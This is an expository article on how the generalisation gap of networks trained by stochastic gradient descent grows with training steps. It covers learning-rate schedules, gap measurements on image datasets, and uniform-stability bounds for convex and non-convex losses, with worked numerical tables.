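# How the generalisation gap of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent grows with training steps, and how learning-rate decay affects it

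## Training steps, learning rates and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them so that the function gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps. A trained network usually does better on its training examples than on new ones. This difference is the generalisation gap, and it tends to widen with more steps. Practitioners nearly always lower the learning rate, the number that scales each step, during training. Whether this slows the growth of the gap is a separate question from whether it improves the network.

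### The update rule

A network that classifies images outputs one probability per class for each image. A loss function turns these probabilities into a single number that is small when the output is good. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when p = 0.9 and 2.30 when p = 0.1. The training loss is the average loss over all n training examples.

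The gradient of the loss, written ∇f, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient lowers the loss. The exact gradient of the training loss would take a pass through all n examples for every move, so SGD makes do with an estimate from one example or from a small random batch. In the one-example form that Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analyse, step t is

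wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ)

Here w is the vector of parameters, ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and zᵢ is the example used at that step. When a step uses a batch of examples, the average of their gradients replaces the single gradient. Either way, the result is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, correct on average, which is why the method is called "stochastic". *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 examples as the usual batch size.

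Some implementations draw examples at random at every step, while others shuffle the training set and work through it in order. One pass through the set is called an epoch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps.

Many experiments on images also use momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous move to the new one. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, write it as vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ − ηₜ∇f(wₜ) and wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + vₜ₊₁. At the common setting μ = 0.9, a constant gradient eventually moves the parameters ten times as far per step as it would under plain SGD with the same learning rate. Learning rates with and without momentum therefore can't be compared directly.

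### Image datasets and networks

Most measurements of the gap come from a few public image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, in colour at 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of training and test images in 100 classes.

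ImageNet is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in the full collection, but in training experiments "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset used for the yearly competition. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so published "test" errors usually come from the validation images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses) fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Image classifiers remain useful for studying the gap because training them many times takes little compute.

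A convolutional network has at least one layer that applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A ResNet, or residual network, is a convolutional network with shortcuts. Each block of layers computes a function F(x) of its input x and outputs F(x) + x, so the block only has to learn a change to its input. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) because very deep networks without shortcuts trained badly. On CIFAR-10, their 56-layer network without shortcuts had a higher training error than their 20-layer one. With shortcuts, they could train networks with 152 layers on ImageNet and more than 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

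### Learning-rate schedules

In 2015, He and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of 0.1, divided it by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000, and stopped at 64,000. With their batch size of 128, the cuts came near epochs 82 and 123 of 164. Staircase schedules like this are still common.

Loshchilov and Hutter proposed a smooth alternative that follows half a cosine wave from a maximum rate down to a minimum:

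ηₜ = ηₘᵢₙ + ½(ηₘₐₓ − ηₘᵢₙ)(1 + cos(πt/T))

The 2016 paper "SGDR: Stochastic Gradient Descent with Warm Restarts" combined cosine learning-rate decay with restarts, at which the rate jumps back to its maximum. Many later users keep the cosine decay but drop the restarts. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, a single cosine sweep over 200 epochs gave a median test error of 3.86%, against 4.13% for a staircase schedule with the same starting rate, a difference of 27 images in a test set of 10,000.

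Proofs more often assume a rate that falls as 1/√t or 1/t. The table compares the five schedules by their cumulative learning rate, which is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. Each schedule starts at η₀ = 0.1 and runs for 64,000 steps. The staircase row uses the learning-rate cuts of He and colleagues.

| Schedule | Formula | Cumulative learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | ηₜ = η₀ | 6,400 |
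| Tenfold cuts | ηₜ = η₀ × 10⁻ᵏ after k cuts | 3,376 |
| Cosine to zero | ηₜ = ½η₀(1 + cos(πt/T)) | 3,200 |
| 1/√t | ηₜ = η₀/√t | about 50 |
| 1/t | ηₜ = η₀/t | about 1.2 |

In the staircase schedule, 95% of the summed learning rate comes before the first cut. Over 64,000 steps, the learning rates in the 1/t schedule add up to only as much as twelve steps at a constant rate of 0.1. Unless η₀ is very large, a theorem about a 1/t schedule may therefore describe a network whose weights have hardly changed. The theorem does not necessarily apply to the staircase and cosine schedules used in practice, even though they also decay.

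### Measuring the gap

The training error is the percentage of training examples that the network misclassifies. The test error is the same percentage for examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error for the same network at the same step. The gap in loss is the test loss minus the training loss.

An invented example shows how the gap and the quality of a network can rise together.

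| Stage of training | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Middle | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Late | 0% | 9% | 9 points |

From the early to the middle stage, the training error falls by 15 points and the gap grows by 5, so the test error falls by 10. The network improves throughout, even though its gap more than quadruples. At the late stage the training error is zero, so the gap equals the test error and can grow further only if the network gets worse on new images.

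A small gap does not by itself mean that a network performs well. A network that picks among ten classes at random has an error of 90% on both the training and test sets, so its gap is zero, and a learning rate close to zero will keep both errors near 90%. If a lower learning rate slows the growth of the gap per step, that is little evidence of better generalisation unless the training error falls as far as it does at the higher rate.

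The size of the gap also varies widely with the task. In 2016 Keskar and colleagues trained several networks to a training accuracy above 99%, using batches of 256 and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The gap was 1.6 points for a simple network on MNIST, 10.8 for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and 36.0 for one on CIFAR-100. A network with more parameters can have a smaller gap. The 1,202-layer ResNet that He and colleagues trained in 2015 had 19.4 million parameters, a training error below 0.1% and a test error of 7.93%, so its gap was at least 7.8 points, which they attributed to overfitting. Loshchilov and Hutter reached a test error of 3.86% in 2016 with a wider, shallower ResNet that had 36.5 million parameters. Its gap cannot have exceeded its test error, so it was at most half as large.

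Papers in this field use "generalization error" to mean different things. Hardt and colleagues define it as training loss minus expected loss on new data, which is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, define it as the absolute difference between the two losses. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) appears to use it for the error on new data itself.

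"Generalization gap" has a second meaning too. Keskar and colleagues use it for the poorer test results of networks trained with large batches. Their deep network on CIFAR-100 reached a test accuracy of 63.1% with batches of 256 and 57.8% with batches of a tenth of the training set, so the gap in their sense was 5.3 points. The differences between training and test accuracy were 36.0 and 41.8 points, and they expressly set those aside as a different subject. (Later researchers traced the large-batch shortfall to too few updates, according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021).)

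### Why the gap in loss can behave differently

Classification error depends only on whether the network ranks the correct class first. Cross-entropy also depends on how confident the network is, and it has no upper limit. Suppose a network misclassifies a test image and gives the correct class a probability of 0.1. If further training makes the network more confident in its wrong answer and that probability falls to 0.001, the loss on the image triples from 2.3 to 6.9, but the classification error doesn't change.

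*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives the long-run form of this effect for a linear classifier whose training data a straight boundary can separate perfectly. The training loss never reaches zero at finite weights, because scaling up weights that separate the data always lowers it further. After t steps of gradient descent with a small constant learning rate, the length of the weight vector grows like log t, while its direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. The training loss falls like 1/t. A test example on the wrong side of that final boundary has a loss proportional to the length of the weight vector, so a single such example makes the test loss grow like log t. The gap in loss therefore grows without limit, though the test error may still be improving.

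They found the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 in 2017 at a constant learning rate. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the test error (measured on validation images) fell from 12.4% to 8.9% and the training error fell from 4% to zero. The gap in error started at 8.4 percentage points, peaked at 10.5 at epoch 200 and ended at 8.9, while the gap in loss grew from 0.42 to 1.18. Anyone who looked only at the loss would conclude that the network was overfitting badly for most of the run.

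Test loss can start to rise soon after a cut in the learning rate, even as test error keeps falling. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. Test loss and test error dropped immediately at the first cut. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. This is one training curve without a constant-rate run for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the cut caused the rise.

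Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split cross-entropy into calibration error, the part that the best possible remapping of the network's probabilities would remove, and refinement error, the remainder. In a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two reached their lowest points at different epochs. Temperature scaling, which rescales the probabilities after training with a single number, removes much of the calibration error without changing the accuracy. Some of a large gap in loss may therefore be overconfidence that is easy to correct. Berta and colleagues add that models trained in a single pass over very large datasets are often well calibrated, but that miscalibration persists when training runs for many epochs, including when developers fine-tune a large model for a particular task.

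### Four properties of the loss

Most proofs about the gap use loss rather than classification error, because classification error jumps between right and wrong and has no useful gradient. They treat the loss on one example as a function f of the parameters and assume some of the following properties, as Hardt and colleagues define them. Each inequality must hold for all parameter vectors u and v.

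A loss is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. A convex loss has no separate valleys where SGD could get stuck.

f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩

A function is strongly convex, with constant γ > 0, if it lies above each of its tangent planes by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point where they touch.

f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (γ/2)‖u − v‖²

The loss is Lipschitz with constant L if the norm of its gradient never exceeds L, so changing the parameters changes the loss by at most L times the distance moved.

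|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖

It is smooth, with constant β, if the gradient itself changes gradually as the parameters move.

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

For a linear classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example x of the positive class is log(1 + exp(−w·x)). This loss is convex and, if x has length at most 1, Lipschitz with L = 1 and smooth with β = 1/4. It is not strongly convex, because it flattens out where the classifier is confidently right. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖² makes it strongly convex, but the gradient of the penalty grows with w, so the penalised loss is Lipschitz only if the parameters stay within a bounded region.

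The training loss of a deep network is generally not convex in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives different parameters but exactly the same function. If the loss were convex, it could be no higher halfway between these two settings than at either one. But at the halfway point the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit, and the loss is usually higher. Deep networks also generally have no single Lipschitz constant L or smoothness constant β that holds for all parameter values, because their layers multiply one another's weights.

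Uniform stability is a limit on how much replacing one training example can change the expected loss on any example. Proofs of it use the Lipschitz constant to turn the distance between two parameter vectors into a limit on the difference in their losses, and the smoothness constant to limit how far one step can move two nearby networks apart.

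## Stability bounds for convex losses

Limiting the influence of each training example is one way to limit the generalisation gap. If swapping one example for another hardly changes the trained model, then the model's loss on an example depends little on having trained on it, and its loss on unseen examples should be about the same. For convex losses, this reasoning leads to an upper bound on the expected gap in loss, equal to a constant times the cumulative learning rate, divided by the number of training examples, n.

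### Uniform stability

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learning algorithm as uniformly stable with constant ε if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any example by at most ε. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2ε.

Their definition covered deterministic algorithms only. SGD picks its examples at random, so Hardt and colleagues averaged over those random choices, and they defined stability by replacement from the start. Write A(S) for the parameters that algorithm A produces from training set S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if

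E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every example z and every pair of twin datasets S and S′, meaning two training sets that are identical except for one example. The expectation covers only the random choices of the algorithm. The datasets and the example z are the worst possible ones.

The definition is not useful for classification error. A deterministic classifier is either right or wrong about an example, so ε can only be 0 or 1, and Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that it is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same classifier for every dataset.

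Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that several methods are stable with ε of order 1/n, including support vector machines, which minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the solution. But they analysed the exact minimiser, and SGD usually stops before reaching it.

### Why stability limits the gap

The proof uses n training examples z₁, …, zₙ and one fresh example z′ drawn from the same source. Let S be the training set and S⁽ⁱ⁾ the same set with z′ in place of zᵢ.

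The algorithm has not seen z′, so the expected test loss is E[f(A(S); z′)]. The expected loss on the i-th training example is E[f(A(S); zᵢ)]. Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. Both are independent draws from the same source, so this changes no expectation, but it turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾:

E[f(A(S); zᵢ)] = E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)]

Subtracting this from the expected test loss gives

E[f(A(S); z′)] − E[f(A(S); zᵢ)] = E[f(A(S); z′) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)] ≤ ε

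The last step holds because S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ differ only in their i-th example. Averaging over all i turns the left-hand side into the expected generalisation gap, which is therefore at most ε.

This bound limits the average gap over training sets, so the gap for a particular training set could be larger. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, but it contains the extra term 4nε√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). That term shrinks with more data only if ε falls faster than 1/√n.

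### Two runs on twin datasets

To find ε for SGD, it is enough to bound the distance between the parameters of two runs on twin datasets, because the loss is Lipschitz. Hardt and colleagues start both runs from the same parameters and give them the same random sequence of positions in the training set. The distance after t steps, dₜ, starts at zero, and each step is one of two kinds.

With probability 1 − 1/n, the step uses an example that the two datasets share. Both runs then follow the gradient of the same function, from different points w and w′. Let g be the difference between the two gradients. The squared distance after the step is

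dₜ² − 2η⟨g, w − w′⟩ + η²‖g‖²

For a convex loss with smoothness constant β, a standard inequality gives ⟨g, w − w′⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β, where g is the difference between the gradients at the two runs' weights, w and w′. If the runs are a distance dₜ apart, their squared distance after a step on the same example is at most dₜ² − η(2/β − η)‖g‖². The step therefore cannot increase the distance as long as η ≤ 2/β. With the loss (β/2)w², for example, each step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηβ|. This factor exceeds 1 when η > 2/β, and both runs then overshoot the minimum so far that they end up further apart.

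With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but neither has norm greater than L, so each run moves at most ηL and the distance between the runs grows by at most 2ηL.

Together, these give

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − 1/n) E[dₜ] + (1/n)(E[dₜ] + 2ηₜL) = E[dₜ] + 2ηₜL/n

Adding up T steps gives an expected distance of at most (2L/n) Σηₜ. Multiplying by L turns this into a bound on the loss:

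expected gap ≤ ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σηₜ

The same bound holds if SGD shuffles the examples at random, because each example still has a 1/n chance of coming up at any given step. Using batches doesn't change the bound either, because a batch of m examples is m times as likely to include the one that differs, but that example contributes only 1/m of the average gradient. Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023) proved the bound in *Select without Fear* for every batch size and every order of examples that does not depend on the data. An epoch with batches of m has m times fewer steps, so at a fixed learning rate larger batches lower the bound per epoch.

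The bound does not include the number of parameters, which is a large part of its appeal for big models. It doesn't include the labels either, so a dataset with random labels gets the same bound as one with correct labels if L and β are the same, even though a model can only memorise random labels. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) lists this insensitivity to the data distribution as a common criticism of uniform stability, and replaces the worst case with an average over datasets.

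The argument depends on shared examples never pushing the runs apart, and small changes to the algorithm can break this condition. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, studied SGD that rounds every update to a fixed grid. Two nearby runs can then round in different directions on the same example. With two or more parameters, the worst-case stability grows like T²/n instead of T/n.

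The original proof also doesn't cover momentum, which Hardt and colleagues suspected might speed up training but worsen generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, showed that for smooth convex losses, a constant momentum μ worsens an average-case form of stability by a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2). This factor is about 32 at μ = 0.9 and does not grow with T.

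### What a schedule does to the bound

The table gives the bound for four schedules that start at a learning rate of 0.01, with n = 50,000 and L = 1. Each step uses one example, so 100 epochs are 5 million steps.

| Schedule | Cumulative learning rate | Bound after 50 epochs | Bound after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Tenfold cuts after epochs 50 and 75 | 26,375 | 1.0 | 1.055 |
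| Cosine to zero | 25,000 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 0.01/√t | about 45 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 |

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so by epoch 100 only the bound for the learning rate 0.01/√t is useful.

One epoch of n steps at rate η adds 2L²η to the bound, regardless of dataset size. The staircase schedule cuts the rate tenfold twice, so the bound grows by 0.02 per epoch before the first cut, 0.002 between the cuts and 0.0002 after the second. Over the last 50 epochs the bound rises by 0.055, compared with 1.0 at the constant rate.

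But cutting the learning rate doesn't reverse earlier growth in the bound, and in this schedule 95% of the growth happens before the first cut. A single tenfold cut after epoch 10 would give a final bound of 0.38. The bound therefore depends much more on when the first cut happens than on how many cuts follow.

Learning rate and number of steps are also interchangeable in the bound. The staircase run of 100 epochs has the same bound as a constant-rate run that stops after 52.75 epochs. So the theorem gives a reason to expect decay to slow the growth of the gap per step, but no reason to prefer decay to stopping early. Any advantage of decay over a shorter run must come from a lower training loss or from something this analysis leaves out.

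### Strongly convex losses

When the loss is γ-strongly convex, a step on a shared example pulls the two runs together. For η ≤ 1/β it multiplies their distance by at most 1 − ηγ, and the recursion becomes

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − ηγ) E[dₜ] + 2ηL/n

The distance now has a ceiling, at the point where the pull ηγd equals the average push 2ηL/n. The learning rate cancels and leaves d = 2L/(γn). Hardt and colleagues conclude that

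expected gap ≤ 2L²/(γn)

after any number of steps. To keep L finite, they also assume that SGD moves the parameters back into a bounded region whenever a step leaves it, and L is the largest gradient inside that region.

If the strong convexity comes from a penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖², the penalty cancels out of the generalisation gap because it is the same on training and test data. With γ = 0.001, n = 50,000 and L close to 1, the bound on the gap is 0.04, compared with 2 for the constant schedule above.

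Here, by contrast, a lower learning rate slows the bound's growth without changing its ceiling. The bound starts at zero and after t steps is 2L²/(γn) × (1 − (1 − ηγ)ᵗ). In the example, it comes within 1% of its ceiling after about 9 epochs at a rate of 0.01 and after about 92 epochs at 0.001. Cutting the rate after the bound has levelled off has no effect on it.

Hardt and colleagues also treat the schedule ηₜ = 1/(γt), for losses between 0 and 1. The bound for this schedule is slightly higher, (2L² + βρ)/(γn), where ρ is the largest possible loss. The extra term, βρ/(γn), accounts for the first β/γ steps, when the learning rate is too high for the runs to contract.

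The bound also agrees with Bousquet and Elisseeff's earlier one for exact minimisers of a penalised loss. Their constant, written in terms of γ and doubled because an example is replaced rather than removed, is also 2L²/(γn), where L bounds the gradient of the loss without its penalty. SGD on a strongly convex loss therefore has essentially the same guarantee at every step as the exact minimiser.

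### How tight the bounds are

An upper bound can grow while the gap itself stays small, so the linear growth for convex losses might have been an artefact of the proof. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of SGD*, showed that it is not, at least for uniform stability. They constructed a smooth, convex, Lipschitz loss and a pair of twin datasets for which

ε ≥ (L/2n) Σηₜ

At L = 1 this is a quarter of the upper bound. The loss in the construction is a quadratic bowl with one flat direction, and it becomes linear further out to keep the gradient bounded. The differing example points one way along the flat direction in one dataset and the opposite way in the other, and all the other examples are orthogonal to it. Each time SGD uses the differing example, the two runs move apart by η, and no update reduces that distance.

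For strongly convex losses, they found a case where ε ≥ 1/(16γn) at a learning rate of 1/(2β). This lower bound confirms the order 1/(γn), but it is 32 times smaller than the upper bound at L = 1. They call the setting with orthogonal examples a corner case, and remark that in practice generalisation does not commonly get worse as training goes on.

Uniform stability is sufficient but not necessary for a small generalisation gap, so an algorithm can be unstable on some contrived pair of datasets and still generalise well on average. Nikolakakis and colleagues addressed this by bounding the gap itself from below. In the worst case over convex, smooth, Lipschitz losses, the expected gap is at least (L²/2n) Σηₜ, again a quarter of the upper bound. For strongly convex losses, it is at least L²/(32γn).

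A one-dimensional version of a linear loss that they use makes the growth easy to see. Let f(w; z) = wz, where each z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and start at w = 0. Each step subtracts ηₜ times the current example, so after T steps w is minus the sum of ηₜ times the example used at step t. The training loss is w times the average of all n training examples. Each example has an expected product of 1/n with that average, because it makes up 1/n of it and is independent of the rest. The expected training loss is therefore −Σηₜ/n. The expected test loss is zero, since a fresh z is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The expected gap is exactly

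(1/n) Σηₜ

This is half the upper bound at L = 1. In this example, cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the gap itself grow ten times more slowly. There is nothing to learn here, so the test loss stays constant and the training loss falls only through memorisation of coin flips.

### The trade-off with optimisation error

The ultimate goal is a low excess test loss, the amount by which the model's test loss exceeds that of the best possible parameters w*. Lei and colleagues write the expected excess as the sum of the generalisation gap and the optimisation error. The optimisation error, which training is meant to reduce, is the amount by which the model's training loss exceeds that of w*.

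Hardt and colleagues combine their bound with a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin on optimisation. Suppose that SGD runs at a constant rate η and outputs the average of its parameters over all T steps. If the starting point lies within distance D of the parameters that minimise the training loss, the optimisation error is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. Averaging also halves the stability bound, because the later steps affect only a few of the averaged parameter vectors. The excess test loss is then at most

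D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ηTL²/n

The first term falls as ηT grows and the last one rises. For runs of many epochs, the bound is smallest when the cumulative learning rate is about D√(n/2)/L, which is 158 for n = 50,000 and D = L = 1. A constant rate of 0.01 passes this total about a third of the way through the first epoch, and the staircase schedule in the table reaches 167 times it. A run of 5 million steps would need a rate of about 0.00003, and its excess test loss would then be at most 0.0063. The best total is proportional to D, so more training is worthwhile when the solution is more distant.

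With the rate tuned this way, the guarantee stays between √2 and √3 times DL/√n, the classical guarantee for a single pass, for any number of epochs. The theory is therefore consistent with training for many epochs at a low rate, but does not explain why that would work better than one epoch at a higher rate.

Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that in the worst case over smooth convex losses, the excess test loss is at least of order 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. The trade-off is therefore real, and training for long enough does lead to overfitting. Their example adds a weak pull towards zero to the coin-flip loss, giving f(w; z) = w²/(2ηT) + zw. The test loss is w²/(2ηT), which is lowest at w = 0. But the average of n coin flips is typically about 1/√n away from zero, and the pull is too weak to stop w from drifting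 to a distance of order ηT/√n. At that distance, the excess test loss is of order ηT/n.

The loss in this example depends on the length of the run. For any fixed strength of the pull, the loss is strongly convex and the drift eventually stops.

Sometimes a single setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every example, as it can when the labels contain no noise. In that case, once ηT exceeds n, the lower bound of Zhang, Teng and Zhang is of order 1/(ηT) + 1/n, which does not rise with further training. They conjecture that SGD can match this bound however long it runs, and they proved this for losses with one parameter and, up to logarithmic factors, for linear regression. If they are right, long training at a high learning rate is harmful mainly when the model has noise to fit.

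All of these results need a smooth loss. If the loss has kinks, two nearby runs on opposite sides of a kink can get very different gradients from the same example, and the distance between the runs can grow at every step. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved that without smoothness, the worst-case excess test loss is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T from the end of the second epoch on. At the best rate for one pass, η of order 1/√n, a single additional pass can raise the excess from order 1/√n to a constant that does not shrink with more data. For a smooth loss with L = 1 and n = 50,000, the stability bound on the gap after two passes at η = 1/√n is only 0.018. Vansover-Hager and colleagues also note that the lower bounds for smooth losses rely on losses that can grow without limit, as the coin-flip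 loss does, and they leave open how quickly SGD can overfit when the loss is both smooth and bounded.

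## Stability bounds for deep networks

The proof for convex losses works because a step on a shared example never moves two runs further apart. Without convexity, such a step can increase the distance between them by an amount proportional to that distance, so small differences can compound. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless proved a bound for non-convex losses that can stay small over many epochs, provided the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the step number.

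### How shared examples separate two runs

Suppose two runs, at w and w′, take a step on the same example. The step changes the difference between them by η times the difference between their gradients, which smoothness limits to β‖w − w′‖. The new distance is therefore at most

(1 + ηβ)‖w − w′‖

The loss −(β/2)w² reaches this limit. Each step takes w to (1 + ηβ)w, so two runs on opposite sides of the maximum at w = 0 move apart faster and faster. Any smooth non-convex loss curves downwards like this in some direction at some point.

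As before, a step has a 1/n chance of using the differing example, which pushes the runs up to 2ηL further apart. The expected distance then obeys

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + ηₜβ) E[dₜ] + 2ηₜL/n

Starting from zero, T steps give

E[d_T] ≤ (2L/βn)(exp(β Σηₜ) − 1)

The bound still depends on the cumulative learning rate, which now appears in an exponent. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives the same formula for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, with training time in place of the cumulative learning rate.

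With L = β = 1 and n = 50,000, the resulting bound on the gap reaches 1 at a cumulative learning rate of about 10, while the convex bound reaches 1 at 25,000. At a constant rate of 0.01, the first takes about 1,000 steps, or 2% of the first epoch, and the second takes 50 epochs.

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain why this leads to a 1/t schedule. For the exponential to grow no faster than a power of T, the cumulative rate can grow no faster than log T. Rates of the form c/t add up to about c log T, so the exponential becomes roughly T^(βc). This schedule alone does not guarantee a small bound. For βc = 1 and T = 5 million (100 epochs of one-example steps), the bound is 200.

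### The burn-in argument

Hardt and colleagues lower the bound by using the fact that two runs are identical until they first use the differing example. They call the time before this happens a "burn-in period". It usually lasts many steps, since the chance that it ends within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, whether SGD shuffles the examples or draws them at random. By the time the runs separate, a c/t schedule has usually made the learning rate small.

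The proof assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, picks a step t₀, and treats early and late separations differently. If the runs separate by step t₀, it makes no attempt to follow them and allows the largest possible difference in loss, which is 1. Otherwise it uses the distance between them:

ε ≤ t₀/n + L · E[d_T | the runs are identical at step t₀]

To bound the second term, consider a single step t after t₀. It has a 1/n chance of using the differing example, and if it does, it pushes the runs at most 2cL/t apart. The remaining steps stretch that push by a factor of at most

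exp(βc(1/(t+1) + … + 1/T)) ≤ (T/t)^(βc)

Adding up the contributions of all steps after t₀ gives

ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) (T/t₀)^(βc)

A later t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice is close to

t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(1+βc)) · T^(βc/(1+βc))

and it leads to the theorem:

ε ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+βc)) · T^(βc/(1+βc))

Without the constants, the bound is of order T^(βc/(1+βc))/n.

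With c = β = L = 1, n = 50,000 and T = 5 million, the best t₀ is step 3,162, about 6% of the way through the first epoch. By then the learning rate has fallen from 1 to 0.0003. Each of the two terms is about 0.063, so the bound is 0.126, or 0.045 without the constant factors. This is far below the simple recursion's 200, which comes mostly from runs that separate within the first few steps, when the rate is close to 1. Later steps could stretch those separations a millionfold, but such runs are rare, and their losses can't differ by more than 1.

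### Where the schedule enters

The constant c scales the learning-rate schedule and appears in the exponent of T. The table shows its effect on the bound for n = 50,000, ignoring constant factors. The last column gives n^(1/(βc)), the number of epochs after which the bound reaches 1.

| βc | Exponent of T | Bound after 100 epochs | Epochs until the bound is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 2.5 billion |
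| 1 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 224 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 25 | 3 |

Halving every learning rate halves the bound for a convex loss, but in the non-convex case here, going from βc = 2 to βc = 1 divides the bound at 100 epochs by 13. Hardt and colleagues offer the theorem as a partial explanation of why neural networks can train for several epochs and still generalise well. The table supports this explanation only when βc is about 2 or less.

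As βc grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound approaches T/n. A bound of T/n needs no assumption about the learning rate, because two runs can differ only if they have used the example on which their training sets differ. The probability of this is at most T/n, and the loss can then differ by at most 1. Ma and colleagues point out that such a bound is useful only when T is much smaller than n, before SGD has used most of the training examples.

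Hardt and colleagues also work out how some common training techniques affect the bound. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters by a factor of 1 − ημ at every step, replaces β with β − μ. This is a tiny change at the usual settings, for example from 10 to 9.9995 when μ = 0.0005. Gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients, limits L. So does dropout, which they model as setting a random part of each gradient to zero. But the bound is proportional to L^(2/(1+βc)), so halving L halves the bound at βc = 1 and lowers it by only 12% at βc = 10.

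### A tighter bound and a counterexample

Zhang and colleagues argue that the burn-in bound is too high. For the rate ηₜ = a/(βt), where a takes the place of βc, and for runs longer than one epoch, they give an upper bound of order

T^a/n^(1+a)

Ignoring constants, the newer bound is the older one raised to the power 1 + a, so it is lower whenever the older bound is below 1, or T^(a/(1+a)) < n. For a = 1 and n = 50,000, this holds for runs of fewer than 2.5 billion steps. After 5 million steps, the older formula gives 0.045 and the newer one 0.002.

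The constants in the bound depend on how SGD samples examples. In the 2021 preprint, the bound has a factor of 2L² for shuffled data and 16L² log n for sampling with replacement, where log n is 10.8 at n = 50,000. The version published in 2022 omits the log n factor.

They also prove a lower bound of the same order, T^a/(6n^(1+a)), for some smooth non-convex loss and some pair of twin datasets. The bound requires a < 0.1, more than n steps and a slightly higher learning rate, a/(0.99βt). They note that it isn't directly comparable with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which requires a loss between 0 and 1, because the loss in their construction has no upper or lower limit.

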